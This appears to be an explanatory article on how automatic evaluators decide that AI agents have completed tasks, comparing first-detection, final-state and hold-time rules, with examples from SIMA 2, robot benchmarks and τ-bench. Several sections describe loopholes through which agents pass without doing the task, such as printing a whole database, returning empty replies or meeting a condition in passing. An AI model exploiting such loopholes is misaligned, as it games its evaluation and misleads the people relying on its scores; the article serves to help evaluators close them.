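# Persistence requirements in the automatic evaluation of AI agents

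## How does an automatic evaluator decide that an agent has finished a task?

A persistence requirement is a rule for scoring AI agents under which an attempt at a task passes only if the sign of success lasts for a set time. A common alternative is to pass the attempt the first time a program detects that sign. The choice matters mainly for agents that play video games, control simulated robots or navigate buildings, because a result there can appear and vanish within a second. Google DeepMind uses the stricter rule for some of the tasks on which it tests SIMA 2, its agent for 3D games. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the team chose this rule because it selects for more intentional behaviour.

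### Agents, policies and rollouts

An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to carry out an instruction. It chooses its actions using a policy, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines as the function that maps what a robot observes to the action it takes. Many recent agents have a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot or game actions. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest such model for robots.

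A review of the same family of models, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), gives the formal version:

$$\pi_{\theta}: \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{L} \times \mathcal{Q} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible images, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of possible instructions, $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of possible readings from the robot's own body (an optional input), and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model learned in training.

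SIMA 2 is a policy of this type for games. It receives video frames of the game screen and a text instruction, and it outputs key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. Like a human player, it sees the screen but has no access to the game's internal variables. The commercial games also run in real time, without pausing while the model computes its next action.

A rollout is one recorded attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls the attempt a trial and the record a transcript. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run several rollouts per task. The SIMA Team specified each training task for SIMA 2 as a starting state of the game, a text instruction and a function that verifies success.

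Rollouts also need a time limit, since an agent that wandered forever would otherwise never fail. The limits can be tight. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the original SIMA agent, focuses on instructions that an agent can complete in less than about ten seconds. Some limits in the SIMA 2 evaluation are as short as three seconds, and the human players the team recruited for comparison often struggled to finish in time.

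The remaining piece is the success condition, a test on the state of the world or the screen that is true or false at each moment. The 2026 review of drone and two-armed robot policies describes a task as complete when the state of the world matches the intent of the instruction. A program cannot look up an intent, so whoever designs the evaluation has to choose an observable fact to stand in for it. In Anthropic's example from outside robotics, an agent may end its work with the message that it has booked a flight, but the evaluator should check whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

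### What each kind of evaluator can detect

Both SIMA projects judge success in three ways, which differ in the facts they can reach.

Ground-truth evaluation reads the state of the simulator. It works in environments that researchers built or adapted for the purpose, such as Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects, and MineDojo, a suite of tasks in Minecraft. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a short function can check an instruction like "lift the cube". Abi Raad and colleagues considered this signal highly reliable. They also used it to catch some kinds of wrong behaviour during a task. Many of their tasks include distractor objects, and an agent that interacts with one fails at once, even if it might have gone on to do the right thing. But the function detects only events that a designer anticipated, and some instructions correspond to no variable in any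 simulator. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

Commercial games generally do not make their internal state accessible, so the teams wrote programmatic checks that use the screen image and the agent's key presses and mouse clicks. Games often announce events in pop-ups and menus, which optical character recognition (software that converts an image of text into text) can read from a video frame. Other checks test the colour of certain pixels. In 2024 the teams used text recognition mainly for two games with a lot of on-screen text, the space game No Man's Sky and the Viking game Valheim, with tasks such as "collect wood" or "open the exosuit menu". SIMA 2's programmatic checks cover eight commercial games. Programmatic checks cost little to run and avoid a rater's subjectivity, but they cannot detect an outcome that leaves no recognisable trace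 on the screen or in the agent's inputs. On-screen text also does not show what led to the event it announces.

Human raters evaluate tasks for which a success function is hard to write. They watch a video of the rollout and mark it as a success or a failure. Because raters do not always agree, the SIMA Team collects five independent ratings per video. Raters cannot see the simulator's variables, but they can see the whole attempt, which affected the results of the 2024 study. The judges in that study had each played the game in question for at least 16 hours, and they were instructed to fail an agent that first did something irrelevant, even if it completed the task afterwards. When the same judges scored experienced human players on a set of No Man's Sky tasks, without knowing that the players were human, the players passed only 60% of the time. Some of the failures seem to have come from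 unnecessary steps, such as opening the starship menu after an instruction to recharge the mining beam. A program that checked only for evidence of a recharged beam would presumably have passed those attempts.

Human raters may be able to take account of more, but Abi Raad and colleagues called human evaluation their slowest and most expensive method. Their evaluation contained 1,485 distinct tasks, so five ratings for a single rollout of each would come to 7,425 ratings, and each new version of the agent would need a new set. The SIMA Team has since enlarged its evaluation sets, often by a factor of ten or more for programmatic tasks. Automatic checks are also used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Every practice attempt must be judged, and SIMA 2 uses a verification function to do this. Any looseness in such a function therefore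 affects what the agent learns as well as how it scores.

A middle course is to have another AI model watch the video. The SIMA Team does this when SIMA 2 trains on its own experience in new games. A Gemini model scores each rollout from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success, and the scoring guide covers both completion and the absence of unnecessary actions. Anthropic describes such graders as flexible and scalable, but also as non-deterministic and in need of calibration against human judgement. For its main comparison of SIMA 1, SIMA 2 and human players, the SIMA Team instead used ground truth, programmatic checks and human raters to determine success rates.

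### "Open the map", from instruction to verdict

Opening a map is a very easy task that illustrates how a programmatic check determines whether an agent has finished. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) lists "open the map" as an example of menu use, among the roughly 600 basic skills on which the company evaluated the first SIMA agent. The SIMA Team names opening the map as one of the few things SIMA 1 could generally do in ASKA, a Viking survival game on which neither SIMA 1 nor SIMA 2 had trained.

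In a rollout of such a task, a script might start the game and load a saved position in which the character stands in the open with the map closed. The agent receives the instruction and the first video frames, then outputs a key press, which opens the map. Meanwhile a second program, the evaluator, takes frames from the same screen and searches them for text. Suppose the map screen has a title that appears nowhere else in the game. The success condition is then "the title is on the screen", which is false at the start and becomes true when the map appears. If the title has not appeared by the time limit, the attempt fails.

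Suppose that the time limit is ten seconds. The map opens after two seconds, another key press closes it half a second later, and the agent walks around for the remaining seven and a half seconds. The success condition correctly returns false, then true for half a second, then false again. These per-frame results don't yet determine whether the agent passed, because the evaluation needs a single result for the whole rollout.

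### A condition and a rule about time

An automatic evaluator combines a success condition with a rule about when, or for how long, the condition must be true. The value $c(t)$ is 1 if the condition is true at time $t$ and 0 if it is false. A rollout therefore produces a string of zeros and ones, which the rule converts into a pass or a fail.

Under the first-detection rule, an attempt passes as soon as the condition is true once, so the half-second map passes. Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, uses this rule. According to Metaworld's *Evaluation*, the agent succeeds if the success flag equals 1 at any point in the episode. The sample code allows up to 500 steps but leaves the loop at the first step on which the flag is raised. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to language models that act in simulated rooms. After each action, its program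 runs a list of true-or-false tests on the state of the world. It returns a success as soon as all of them hold, and a failure if 24 actions go by without that happening. RLinf, a toolkit for training robot policies, also uses the rule, and its *Logs and Results* documentation defines task success rate as "at least one success per episode".

The final-state rule passes an attempt if the condition is true when the attempt ends. The same rollout fails under this rule because the map is closed at ten seconds. The *Setup* guide for ManiSkill, another robot simulator, recommends recording the results of both rules, as `success_once` and `success_at_end`. This is possible only because ManiSkill's evaluation lets a rollout continue after the first success. If the code stops the rollout at that point, nobody can later work out whether the agent would have passed under a different rule.

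Under a persistence requirement, the evaluator passes an attempt only if the condition stays true for a set time, called the hold time. For example, SIMA 2 requires on-screen text to remain for several seconds.

An evaluator can also test the condition when the agent makes a declared stop, which is an explicit action or message saying that it has finished. When the SIMA Team recorded human players on set tasks, an episode similarly ended when the player decided that the task was done, or at the time limit if that came first. With a declared stop, an agent that opens the map for half a second passes only if it declares itself finished while the map is open.

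The agent, its key presses and the success condition are identical in all of these cases, yet the rollout passes under one rule, fails under two and could go either way under another. A reported success rate therefore depends on the rule as much as on the condition, but readers often see only a description of the task. A pass also establishes a different fact under each rule. Under first detection, it shows that the map was on the screen at some moment, under the final-state rule that it was there at the end, and under a persistence requirement that it stayed for the length of the hold time. A declared stop adds that the agent gave its own signal while the map was showing. These facts concern the map and its timing, but people usually want to learn from an evaluation whether the agent was trying to open the map and could tell that it had done so. How much evidence of that does a pass under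 each rule provide?

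## How can an agent pass a task it was not trying to do?

Under the first-detection rule, the success condition can become true when the agent was not acting to bring it about, so a pass may be no evidence that the agent was trying to do the task. Such an accidental completion can happen in at least five ways. The agent may pass through the goal state on its way elsewhere, produce it as a by-product of another goal, or reach it by random or repeated action. It may meet the threshold for success before the physical result is secure. The detector may also report a goal state that never existed. A hold time can catch some of these passes but not others.

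### Scoring the best instant

In terms of $c(t)$, the zero-or-one value of the success condition, the first-detection score of a rollout of length $T$ is

$$S_{\text{first}} = \max_{0 \le t \le T} c(t)$$

The maximum depends only on the best instant of the rollout. Nothing the agent does afterwards can lower the score, and a longer time limit can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

This favours activity. Suppose that an agent with no interest in the task makes $n$ moves, and that each move has a small probability $p$ of making the condition true, independently of the others. The probability of a pass is then

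$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each move has a probability $p$ of 1% of meeting the success condition by accident, the agent has about a 10% chance of passing within ten moves and about a 63% chance within a hundred. These figures assume that moves are independent, which real moves are not. For example, a robot arm stuck in a corner can make the same useless motion a hundred times. Still, an agent that presses more keys and bumps into more objects will usually visit more states, and it passes if any one of them meets the success condition.

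Some researchers adopt the rule knowingly. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using rewards that a model assigns from video, accepts transient successes, such as briefly lifting an object, and cites earlier work on robot learning that did the same. An arm that grasps an object, lifts it and then drops it has arguably done what "lift the object" requires, but an arm that knocks the object upwards while reaching for something else gets the same score.

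### On the way elsewhere, or in the course of another task

An agent cycling through a game's menus to find the inventory may briefly open the map. A check for "open the map" that passes an attempt as soon as it detects the map will pass this one.

*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same time pattern in a simulated robot. A language-model agent completes long tasks by choosing among learned skills, each with several policies. The researchers tested one policy for turning a peg and placing it ready for insertion, from twelve demonstrated states. All twelve runs first met the success criterion between steps 347 and 384, but none still met it at the final check at step 570. The policy scored 0 out of 12 because only the final state counted. It would have scored 12 out of 12 if a run had passed as soon as it met the criterion.

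The policy had learned from demonstrations of this skill, so it did not reach the state by accident. But a policy that passed through the state while pursuing a different goal could produce the same sequence of zeros and ones. Jiang and colleagues consider the zero the misleading score, because the peg-insertion skill could have taken over during the interval. A brief visit can be useful if another component is ready to act on it. Requiring a hold time longer than the visit would reject all twelve runs, whatever the reason for the visit.

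A pass is harder to catch when it is a by-product of other behaviour. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. In its LIBERO-Goal section, one scene supports ten tasks. Xie and Alanwar replaced the instruction with gibberish or an empty string, then checked the goals of all ten tasks to see what the policy had done. It had fallen back on a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. It still completed the task under evaluation in 10 to 13% of episodes, because that task was sometimes the default.

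A hold time would not have removed those passes, because a bowl on a stove is a self-maintaining outcome, meaning that it stays in place without further action. Once the policy has put it there, the condition remains true however long the hold time is.

### Random and repeated action

Developers can measure how much luck contributes to an agent's results by testing a script that acts at random. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, used a script that contains no language model and presses a random valid key on every trial. The script completed ten sessions of each of ten tasks. In an initial run, random responding passed some of the checks too easily, so the developers tightened two, dropped a third and replaced a fourth. In the later run, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions. Its overall score was still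 well above zero, partly because it received full marks for reaching the end of each experiment.

Agents are much less likely to pass physical manipulation tasks by luck. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), which tests the memory of robot policies, ran a policy that chose its actions uniformly at random and found that chance contributed nothing to success rates. If a task requires an arm to reach, grasp and carry in the right order, random movements will almost never complete it.

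Even when random actions score zero on a task, a competent agent can still pass it by luck. A policy may have learned to pick up objects well but remember nothing about which one to choose. If only one of $k$ objects is correct, such a policy can guess correctly about once in $k$ attempts. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* therefore calculates a separate floor for seven tasks in which the robot must choose from a fixed set.

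Repeating an action makes a lucky pass more likely. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, point out that a policy can repeat an action until something happens. Their benchmark credits a repeated action only if it satisfies a new requirement. Text-based tasks have a similar weakness when the evaluator searches an answer for a required string. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests using a company's database. An agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the output would then include the expected text.

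A hold time catches random or repeated action only if the agent's next actions undo the result. An agent that keeps pressing the map key opens the map and closes it again, so the condition never stays true for long. An agent that swings an axe at everything in sight until it has collected some wood keeps the wood, so it still passes.

### The block that was still falling

Sometimes an agent is pursuing the right goal but the evaluator passes it too early. In one task, Jiang and colleagues' robot had to store a block in a drawer and leave the drawer open. In a run with a reduced version of their system, the evaluator counted the block as stored while it was still in the air. The simulator recorded positions 20 times per second, and between the last two the block fell about 8 centimetres, an average speed of about 1.66 metres per second. The success condition was geometric, so a block falling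 through the right region satisfied it as well as one at rest.

Jiang and colleagues had written a persistence requirement that the goal must hold for 300 steps, or 15 seconds. However, the executor, the program that runs each chosen skill, interrupted the skill at the first step that satisfied the goal. The agent then finished the episode, so the 300-step hold never took effect. This happened in all 195 successful episodes on the two sets of tests that involved altered or newly combined tasks. A language-model agent chose the skills in 173 of these episodes, and a fixed rule chose them in the other 22.

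Jiang and colleagues disclose the problem in an appendix and state that their results do not establish sustained stability. The block may well have landed in the drawer and stayed there, in which case the run would have passed a working hold condition a little later, but the episode ended too early to tell. In other evaluations too, a hold condition in the evaluator's code does not guarantee that any rollout had to satisfy it, because any component that ends the attempt at the first success will override it.

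A more specific success condition can solve the same problem without a wait. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, a deposit counts only after the robot has released the object and something at the target supports it, so a falling block would be rejected immediately. For a dial, they require the reading to remain stable after the robot lets go, which is closer to a persistence requirement. An evaluator with access only to a game screen usually cannot test for support or release, so waiting is the obvious substitute.

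### Misreadings by the detector

The remaining route involves no goal state. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes an agent, based on the model GPT-6.1-Sol, that had to place a fan. The placement passed the agent's own completion check but failed the benchmark's official check.

Such errors are common when AI models judge whether other agents have succeeded. *VeriCUA* (2026) measured the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that a judge passes, for agents that operate computers and phones. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the rate was 27.9% for a vision-language model and 25.9% for automatically generated checks. On AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps, the rates were 15.4% and 16.9%. VeriCUA's own verifier, which explores the application before deciding and may decline to give a verdict, reduced the rate to 13.9% on OSWorld and 7.7% on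 AndroidWorld. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a larger improvement on its own test set, from above 30% for earlier judges to between 1% and 8%.

Model judges can also be inconsistent. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the judge of the MCP-Atlas benchmark the same input twice. The judge's verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output.

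The judges in these studies give a verdict on a complete attempt, so a hold time cannot be applied to it. A hold time can be applied to a detector that examines every frame, such as text recognition on a game screen. Such a detector's errors accumulate over a rollout as lucky moves do, and under first detection a single false reading is enough for a pass. A hold time would filter out a misreading that lasts one or two frames, but not an error with a stable cause. For example, a signpost in the game world may bear the same word as the title of the map screen, and that word stays legible for as long as the agent faces the sign.

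### When the scene gives the task away

An agent can also achieve the right result through skilled, purposeful action without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues warned of this when they evaluated the first SIMA agent. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, the agent may work out that it should cut the carrot, whatever the instruction is. They recommended using scenes that allow many actions and, ideally, testing several instructions from the same starting state.

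Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a version of SIMA that never received any language, to measure how often plausible behaviour alone would pass a task. On the No Man's Sky tasks that human players passed 60% of the time, this version succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA. The gap supports their conclusion that SIMA uses language and that their tasks test for it, but 11% is substantial for an agent that cannot know its task, particularly since strict human judges did the scoring. Some of the instructions were as simple as "walk forward", which an agent might well do anyway.

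A policy that never sees its instructions can succeed far more often when each scene has only one task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy on images without instructions and tested it on LIBERO's four suites. On the three suites where each scene corresponds to a single task, the policy succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time. The version with instructions did only slightly better on two of these suites and slightly worse on the third. On LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks in one scene, the policy without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The version with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time.

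Removing the instruction shows whether a policy needs it, but a policy that doesn't need an instruction might still follow one when given it. Xie and Alanwar tested this by keeping the scene fixed and replacing the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, but in at most 1% on LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects identifies the usual task. There it kept doing the usual task in 97 to 100% of episodes, even when the instruction named a different object in plain view. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference to its success either, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already found much the same with blank instructions.

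This behaviour depends on how developers train the policy. A second policy, π0.5, followed the substituted instruction in 28% of LIBERO-Object episodes, did the usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. Under either policy, an object can stay at its destination indefinitely, so a persistence requirement would not distinguish an agent that followed its instruction from one that ignored it.

### Agents that do nothing

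In the most extreme case, an agent passes a task by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. On the airline tasks, it did better than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark appeared, which passed 35%.

One benchmark includes deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, so the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where a model judge accepts an empty reply as correct for tasks whose expected answer is "N/A".

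The problem persisted in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Zhang and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on 146 of its airline and banking tasks. The reference solution makes no change to the database in 24 of the airline tasks, and the do-nothing agent received full marks on 23 of them. The remaining task also required the agent's messages to include particular information.

An agent that does nothing fails on some other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty patch for 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix faults in software, and it failed every time. A do-nothing agent also failed all 72 tasks they tested from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, in which agents work at a command line. These tasks start with the success condition unmet, so passing requires some work, whereas an unchanged database already meets the τ-bench condition.

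Robot benchmarks can have the same fault in their partial scores. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five trained policies on 36 factory-style tasks, with 360 rollouts each, and none of them completed a single task. All five still scored between 11.2% and 12.5% on the share of slots holding the correct workpiece at the end. About 12.3% of the slots were already filled correctly before the robot moved. A separate measure that counts only new transfers was zero for four policies and 0.4% for the fifth.

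A hold time cannot catch a do-nothing pass, because the condition is true throughout the rollout and will satisfy any hold that fits into it. The evaluator has to check that the condition was false at the start or, where the right outcome is no change, examine what the agent told the customer. Running a do-nothing agent before releasing a benchmark exposes most of these cases with little effort. Zhang and colleagues build a similar test into Veritas, their system for generating evaluators automatically. It tests each new evaluator on an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, and regenerates the evaluator if that attempt passes.

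## What exactly does a persistence requirement ask?

For some game tasks, SIMA 2 passes only if the on-screen text that signals success stays visible for several seconds. The SIMA Team adopted this rule in place of one that counted a success as soon as the text was detected. The team says the new rule selects for more intentional behaviour, which the agent demonstrates by pausing when it considers the task complete. The rule covers "applicable tasks", but the team's description does not list those tasks or give an exact duration.

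Reproducing the rule requires knowing more than the duration. SIMA 2's shortest tasks have three-second limits, which leave little or no time for a hold of several seconds, so these tasks must either use a different rule or allow checking to continue past the limit. The designer also has to decide how often the program reads the screen, when the clock starts, whether the agent can keep pressing keys in the meantime, and what happens if the text disappears and comes back. Any of these decisions can change whether the same rollout passes.

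### Four rules for one condition

A program tests a success condition at intervals, so a rollout produces a list of samples $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_N$. A rollout satisfies the first-detection rule if at least one sample is true, a persistence requirement if $n$ consecutive samples are true, and the final-state rule if the last sample is true. The evaluator can also latch the condition, which means it records the first true sample and keeps that record for the rest of the rollout, even if later samples are false.

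Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can express all four rules. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that uses this logic to check simulated robots while they act. Their version looks only backwards, from the current step to earlier ones. It has three operators that involve time:

- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, or "historically", is true if $\varphi$ was true at every step from $b$ steps ago to $a$ steps ago.
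- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, or "once", is true if $\varphi$ was true at one or more steps in that window.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{S}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, or "since", is true if $\varphi_2$ was true at some step in that window and $\varphi_1$ has been true at every step after it, up to now.

With $c$ as the success condition, the four rules are as follows.

| Rule | Formula | When the evaluator applies it |
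|---|---|---|
| True once | $c$ | At every sample, until it is true |
| True for $n$ consecutive samples | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,n-1]}\,c$ | At every sample from the $n$th onwards, until it is true |
| True at the end | $c$ | At the last sample only |
| Latched | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,N-1]}\,c$ | At the last sample only |

The persistence requirement can be met only from the $n$th sample onward, because before that the window would extend back past the start of the rollout. If a shorter window counted, "every step in the window" could mean a single step, and one true sample at the start would be enough to meet the requirement.

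First detection takes the maximum of the samples. A persistence requirement takes the minimum within each window of $n$ samples, then the maximum across all windows:

$$S_{\text{hold}} = \max_{n \le k \le N}\;\; \min_{k-n+1 \le j \le k} c_j$$

The minimum over a window is 1 only if every sample in the window is true, and the maximum over all windows is 1 if at least one such window exists. Setting $n = 1$ gives the first-detection rule. Increasing $n$ can remove passes but never add any.

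If the condition compares a measurement with a threshold, the same formula can give a margin, which Mensah and Kress-Gazit call a robustness score. It is positive when the robot meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For a hold, the score is the smallest margin in the window. In one rollout, a robot had to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket, and its placement counted as a success by 0.056 mm, about the thickness of a hair. A hold that began there would fail if the box slid that far.

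In practice, a program can apply a persistence requirement with a single counter that returns to zero whenever the condition fails:

```
count = 0
for each sample c:
    if c is true:
        count = count + 1
    else:
        count = 0
    if count equals n:
        pass and stop
fail
```

The loop must keep running after the first true sample. In Jiang and colleagues' drawer task it did not, so the 15-second hold never took effect.

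Suppose the task is "open the map", the program reads the screen every half second, and $n = 3$. The agent opens the map briefly, closes it, opens it again for a little longer, and closes it for good.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map on screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
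| Latch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attempt passes at sample 3 if the condition has to be true once, and at sample 7 if it has to be true for three consecutive samples. It also passes if the evaluator latches the condition, but it fails under the final-state rule. With $n = 4$, it would fail the persistence requirement too. If the agent then reopened the map just before the tenth sample, the attempt would pass the final-state rule but still fail the four-sample hold, so neither rule is simply a stricter version of the other.

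Latching gives the same result as "true once" when a task has only one condition, but it becomes useful when there are several. In *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI agents control a simulated robot arm. One task is to open a drawer, put cookies and chocolate inside, and close it. The drawer cannot be open and closed at once, so the evaluator has to record that the robot opened it.

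For two other tasks, Diao and colleagues use the final-state rule. The robot must put a moka pot and a frying pan on their stoves, turn both stoves on and open a microwave, in any order. A goal that was met earlier does not count if it is no longer met when the episode ends. If the evaluator instead permanently credited each goal once it was met, a robot could turn on a stove, knock the control back to off while moving the pan, and still receive credit for the stove.

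### How often to sample

In *Use Across Diverse Tasks and Embodiments*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce RobotWorld, a benchmark of 84 simulated robot tasks. They point out that its hold conditions are checked at the evaluator's sampling rate. The program has no information about whether a condition holds between samples.

In the map example, three consecutive true samples span one second. A visit to the map that lasts less than a second can never produce three true samples, and a visit of a second and a half always will. Between those lengths, the verdict depends on when the samples fall.

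Less frequent sampling makes first detection harder to satisfy, because the map can open and close between two samples. It makes a hold easier to satisfy, because the evaluator can miss a brief closure that would have reset the count. Two evaluators that both require "three seconds" can therefore give different results for the same flickering screen if one samples it ten times per second and the other once.

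A hold time counted in samples also varies in length between environments. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long robot tasks whose simulations accept commands at different rates. The simulation accepts 30 commands per second for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of rings on pegs, and 60 for a 2 × 2 twisting cube. A hold of 30 control steps would last one second in the Tower of Hanoi but only half a second with the cube. The benchmark states its hold times in seconds, which avoids the problem.

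### When the clock starts and stops

With this counter, an agent can try as many times as the rollout allows. In the map example, the agent passed with a hold that began on the second visit. An evaluator could instead start counting at the first success and never restart the count. The attempt would then fail at sample 4, because the map had already closed.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested rollouts in this stricter way. They reran attempts that a benchmark had counted as successes, let the policy act for 20 more control steps (one second) after the first success, and checked whether the goal held throughout that second. Holding the goal throughout a later second would also have satisfied the formula, but the reruns ended too soon to include one.

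The clock can also wait for the agent to finish. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LabUtopia*, test robots in simulated chemistry laboratories and require the goal to hold for two seconds after the robot completes the final stage of the task. If the task is to open a cabinet door, the door must stay at the required position for two seconds after the robot releases the handle. The "since" operator can express this:

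$$c\;\,\mathbf{S}_{[2\,\mathrm{s},\,2\,\mathrm{s}]}\;\,\textit{finished}$$

Here *finished* is true only at the step when the robot completes its last action. The formula is true if that step was two seconds ago and the door has been in position at every step since. Time when the door was in position but the robot was still pulling it does not count toward the two seconds.

A designer can instead require the conditions to be met at the end of the rollout. In one RobotWorld task, an aerial robot must hover with a payload and stay within all its stability limits at the same time for at least the final two seconds. An agent that steadied the payload for ten seconds but lost control at the end would fail.

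Each version must also fit within the task's time limit. In Chen and colleagues' tasks with moving objects, events can have deadlines of 5 to 20 seconds, and the hold must finish before the deadline. With a ten-second deadline and a one-second hold, the robot has nine seconds to reach the goal. If the agent ends the episode early, the evaluator judges the evidence it already has and allows no extra time for objects to settle. An agent that places the last ring correctly and immediately declares itself finished can therefore fail because the one-second hold is incomplete.

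### Who is in control during the hold

Li and colleagues' benchmark and Mensah and Kress-Gazit's reruns both check whether an object stays in the required state. In the benchmark, timing starts after the robot has executed its final action. In the reruns, the policy was still choosing actions throughout the extra second, so it could undo its own work.

SIMA 2's rule belongs with the reruns if the agent can still use the keyboard and mouse while the text is on the screen. The SIMA Team's explanation suggests that it can, since a pause is evidence about an agent only if the agent could have kept acting.

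How an agent waits depends on how time passes in its environment. In RobotWorld, the physics stops while the agent thinks, so thinking time doesn't count toward a two-second hold. The agent has to send commands that keep the robot where it is.

One of Diao and colleagues' rollouts includes such a wait, although for a different purpose. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to find the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs. After lifting each mug, it sent 20 commands over one second to hold still with the gripper closed, and then read the force on the arm.

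SIMA 2's commercial games run in real time, so a slow agent could satisfy part of a persistence requirement simply because its next key press had not arrived yet.

### What happens after a lapse

Yang and colleagues treat a violation of the required condition in two ways. In a continuous hold, a violation resets the clock and the agent can try again. In a fixed window, the condition must be true throughout a specified interval, so the agent fails if it violates the condition at any point, even if it later recovers. A balancing robot that wobbles out of bounds and recovers could still complete a continuous hold, but it would fail a fixed window that included the wobble.

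Some tasks need the stricter treatment for the whole episode. In another RobotWorld task, a vehicle must reverse into a parking space without crossing a boundary. Any crossing is in effect a permanent failure, even if the vehicle ends in the correct position. Chen and colleagues treat violations of their task rules the same way, and those rules remain binding until the episode ends.

A designer can also tolerate short lapses. Mensah and Kress-Gazit did this with contact force when a robot pressed the button on a stove. Their initial limit of 140 newtons treated a brief spike and a sustained press as the same violation. They replaced it with

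$$(f < 280)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5\,\mathrm{s}]}\,(f < 140)$$

where $f$ is the force in newtons and $\wedge$ means "and". The force may exceed 140 newtons but has to fall below that level again within half a second, and it must never reach 280.

The same construction would work for text that a program occasionally misreads. The formula $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,3\,\mathrm{s}]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5\,\mathrm{s}]}\,c$ requires that, at every step in the last three seconds, the program had detected the text within the previous half second. A single missed frame would no longer restart the three-second count. However, a dwell time of two and a half seconds would be enough to pass, because each detection counts for the next half second, even if the text has gone.

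### Hold times in use

The hold times in these benchmarks range from half a second to several seconds, and they guard against different failures.

| Source and task | Requirement | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA Team, some game tasks | Text on screen for several seconds | A menu that the agent opens in passing |
| Li and colleagues, laboratory tasks | Goal holds for 2 s after the final stage | A door that swings back after release |
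| Chen and colleagues, bookshelf | All placement rules hold for 0.5 s | A book that is still toppling |
| Chen and colleagues, Rubik's cube | Stable for 0.5 s, with the cube returned and released | A cube that is in place only while the robot holds it |
| Chen and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Stable for 1 s | A ring that has not settled on its peg |
| Chen and colleagues, interlocking puzzle | Stable for 2 s after assembly or 1 s after disassembly | A structure that falls apart on release |
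| Chen and colleagues, launcher with protected targets | At least 3 s of observation after the last required hit | Delayed damage to a protected target |
| Yang and colleagues, hovering with a payload | Within all limits for at least the final 2 s | A payload that swings through the right position |
| Diao and colleagues, cooking area | All five goals true at the end | A later action that undoes an earlier one |

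Most of these holds give objects time to come to rest, but the three-second observation period lets the evaluator detect a violation that happens after the required hit. In Chen and colleagues' launcher tasks, the robot fires projectiles at targets, sometimes by way of rolling objects, dominoes or collapsing structures. Some tasks also include targets that the robot must not hit, and a shot can strike the right target but set off a collapse that reaches a protected one a moment later.

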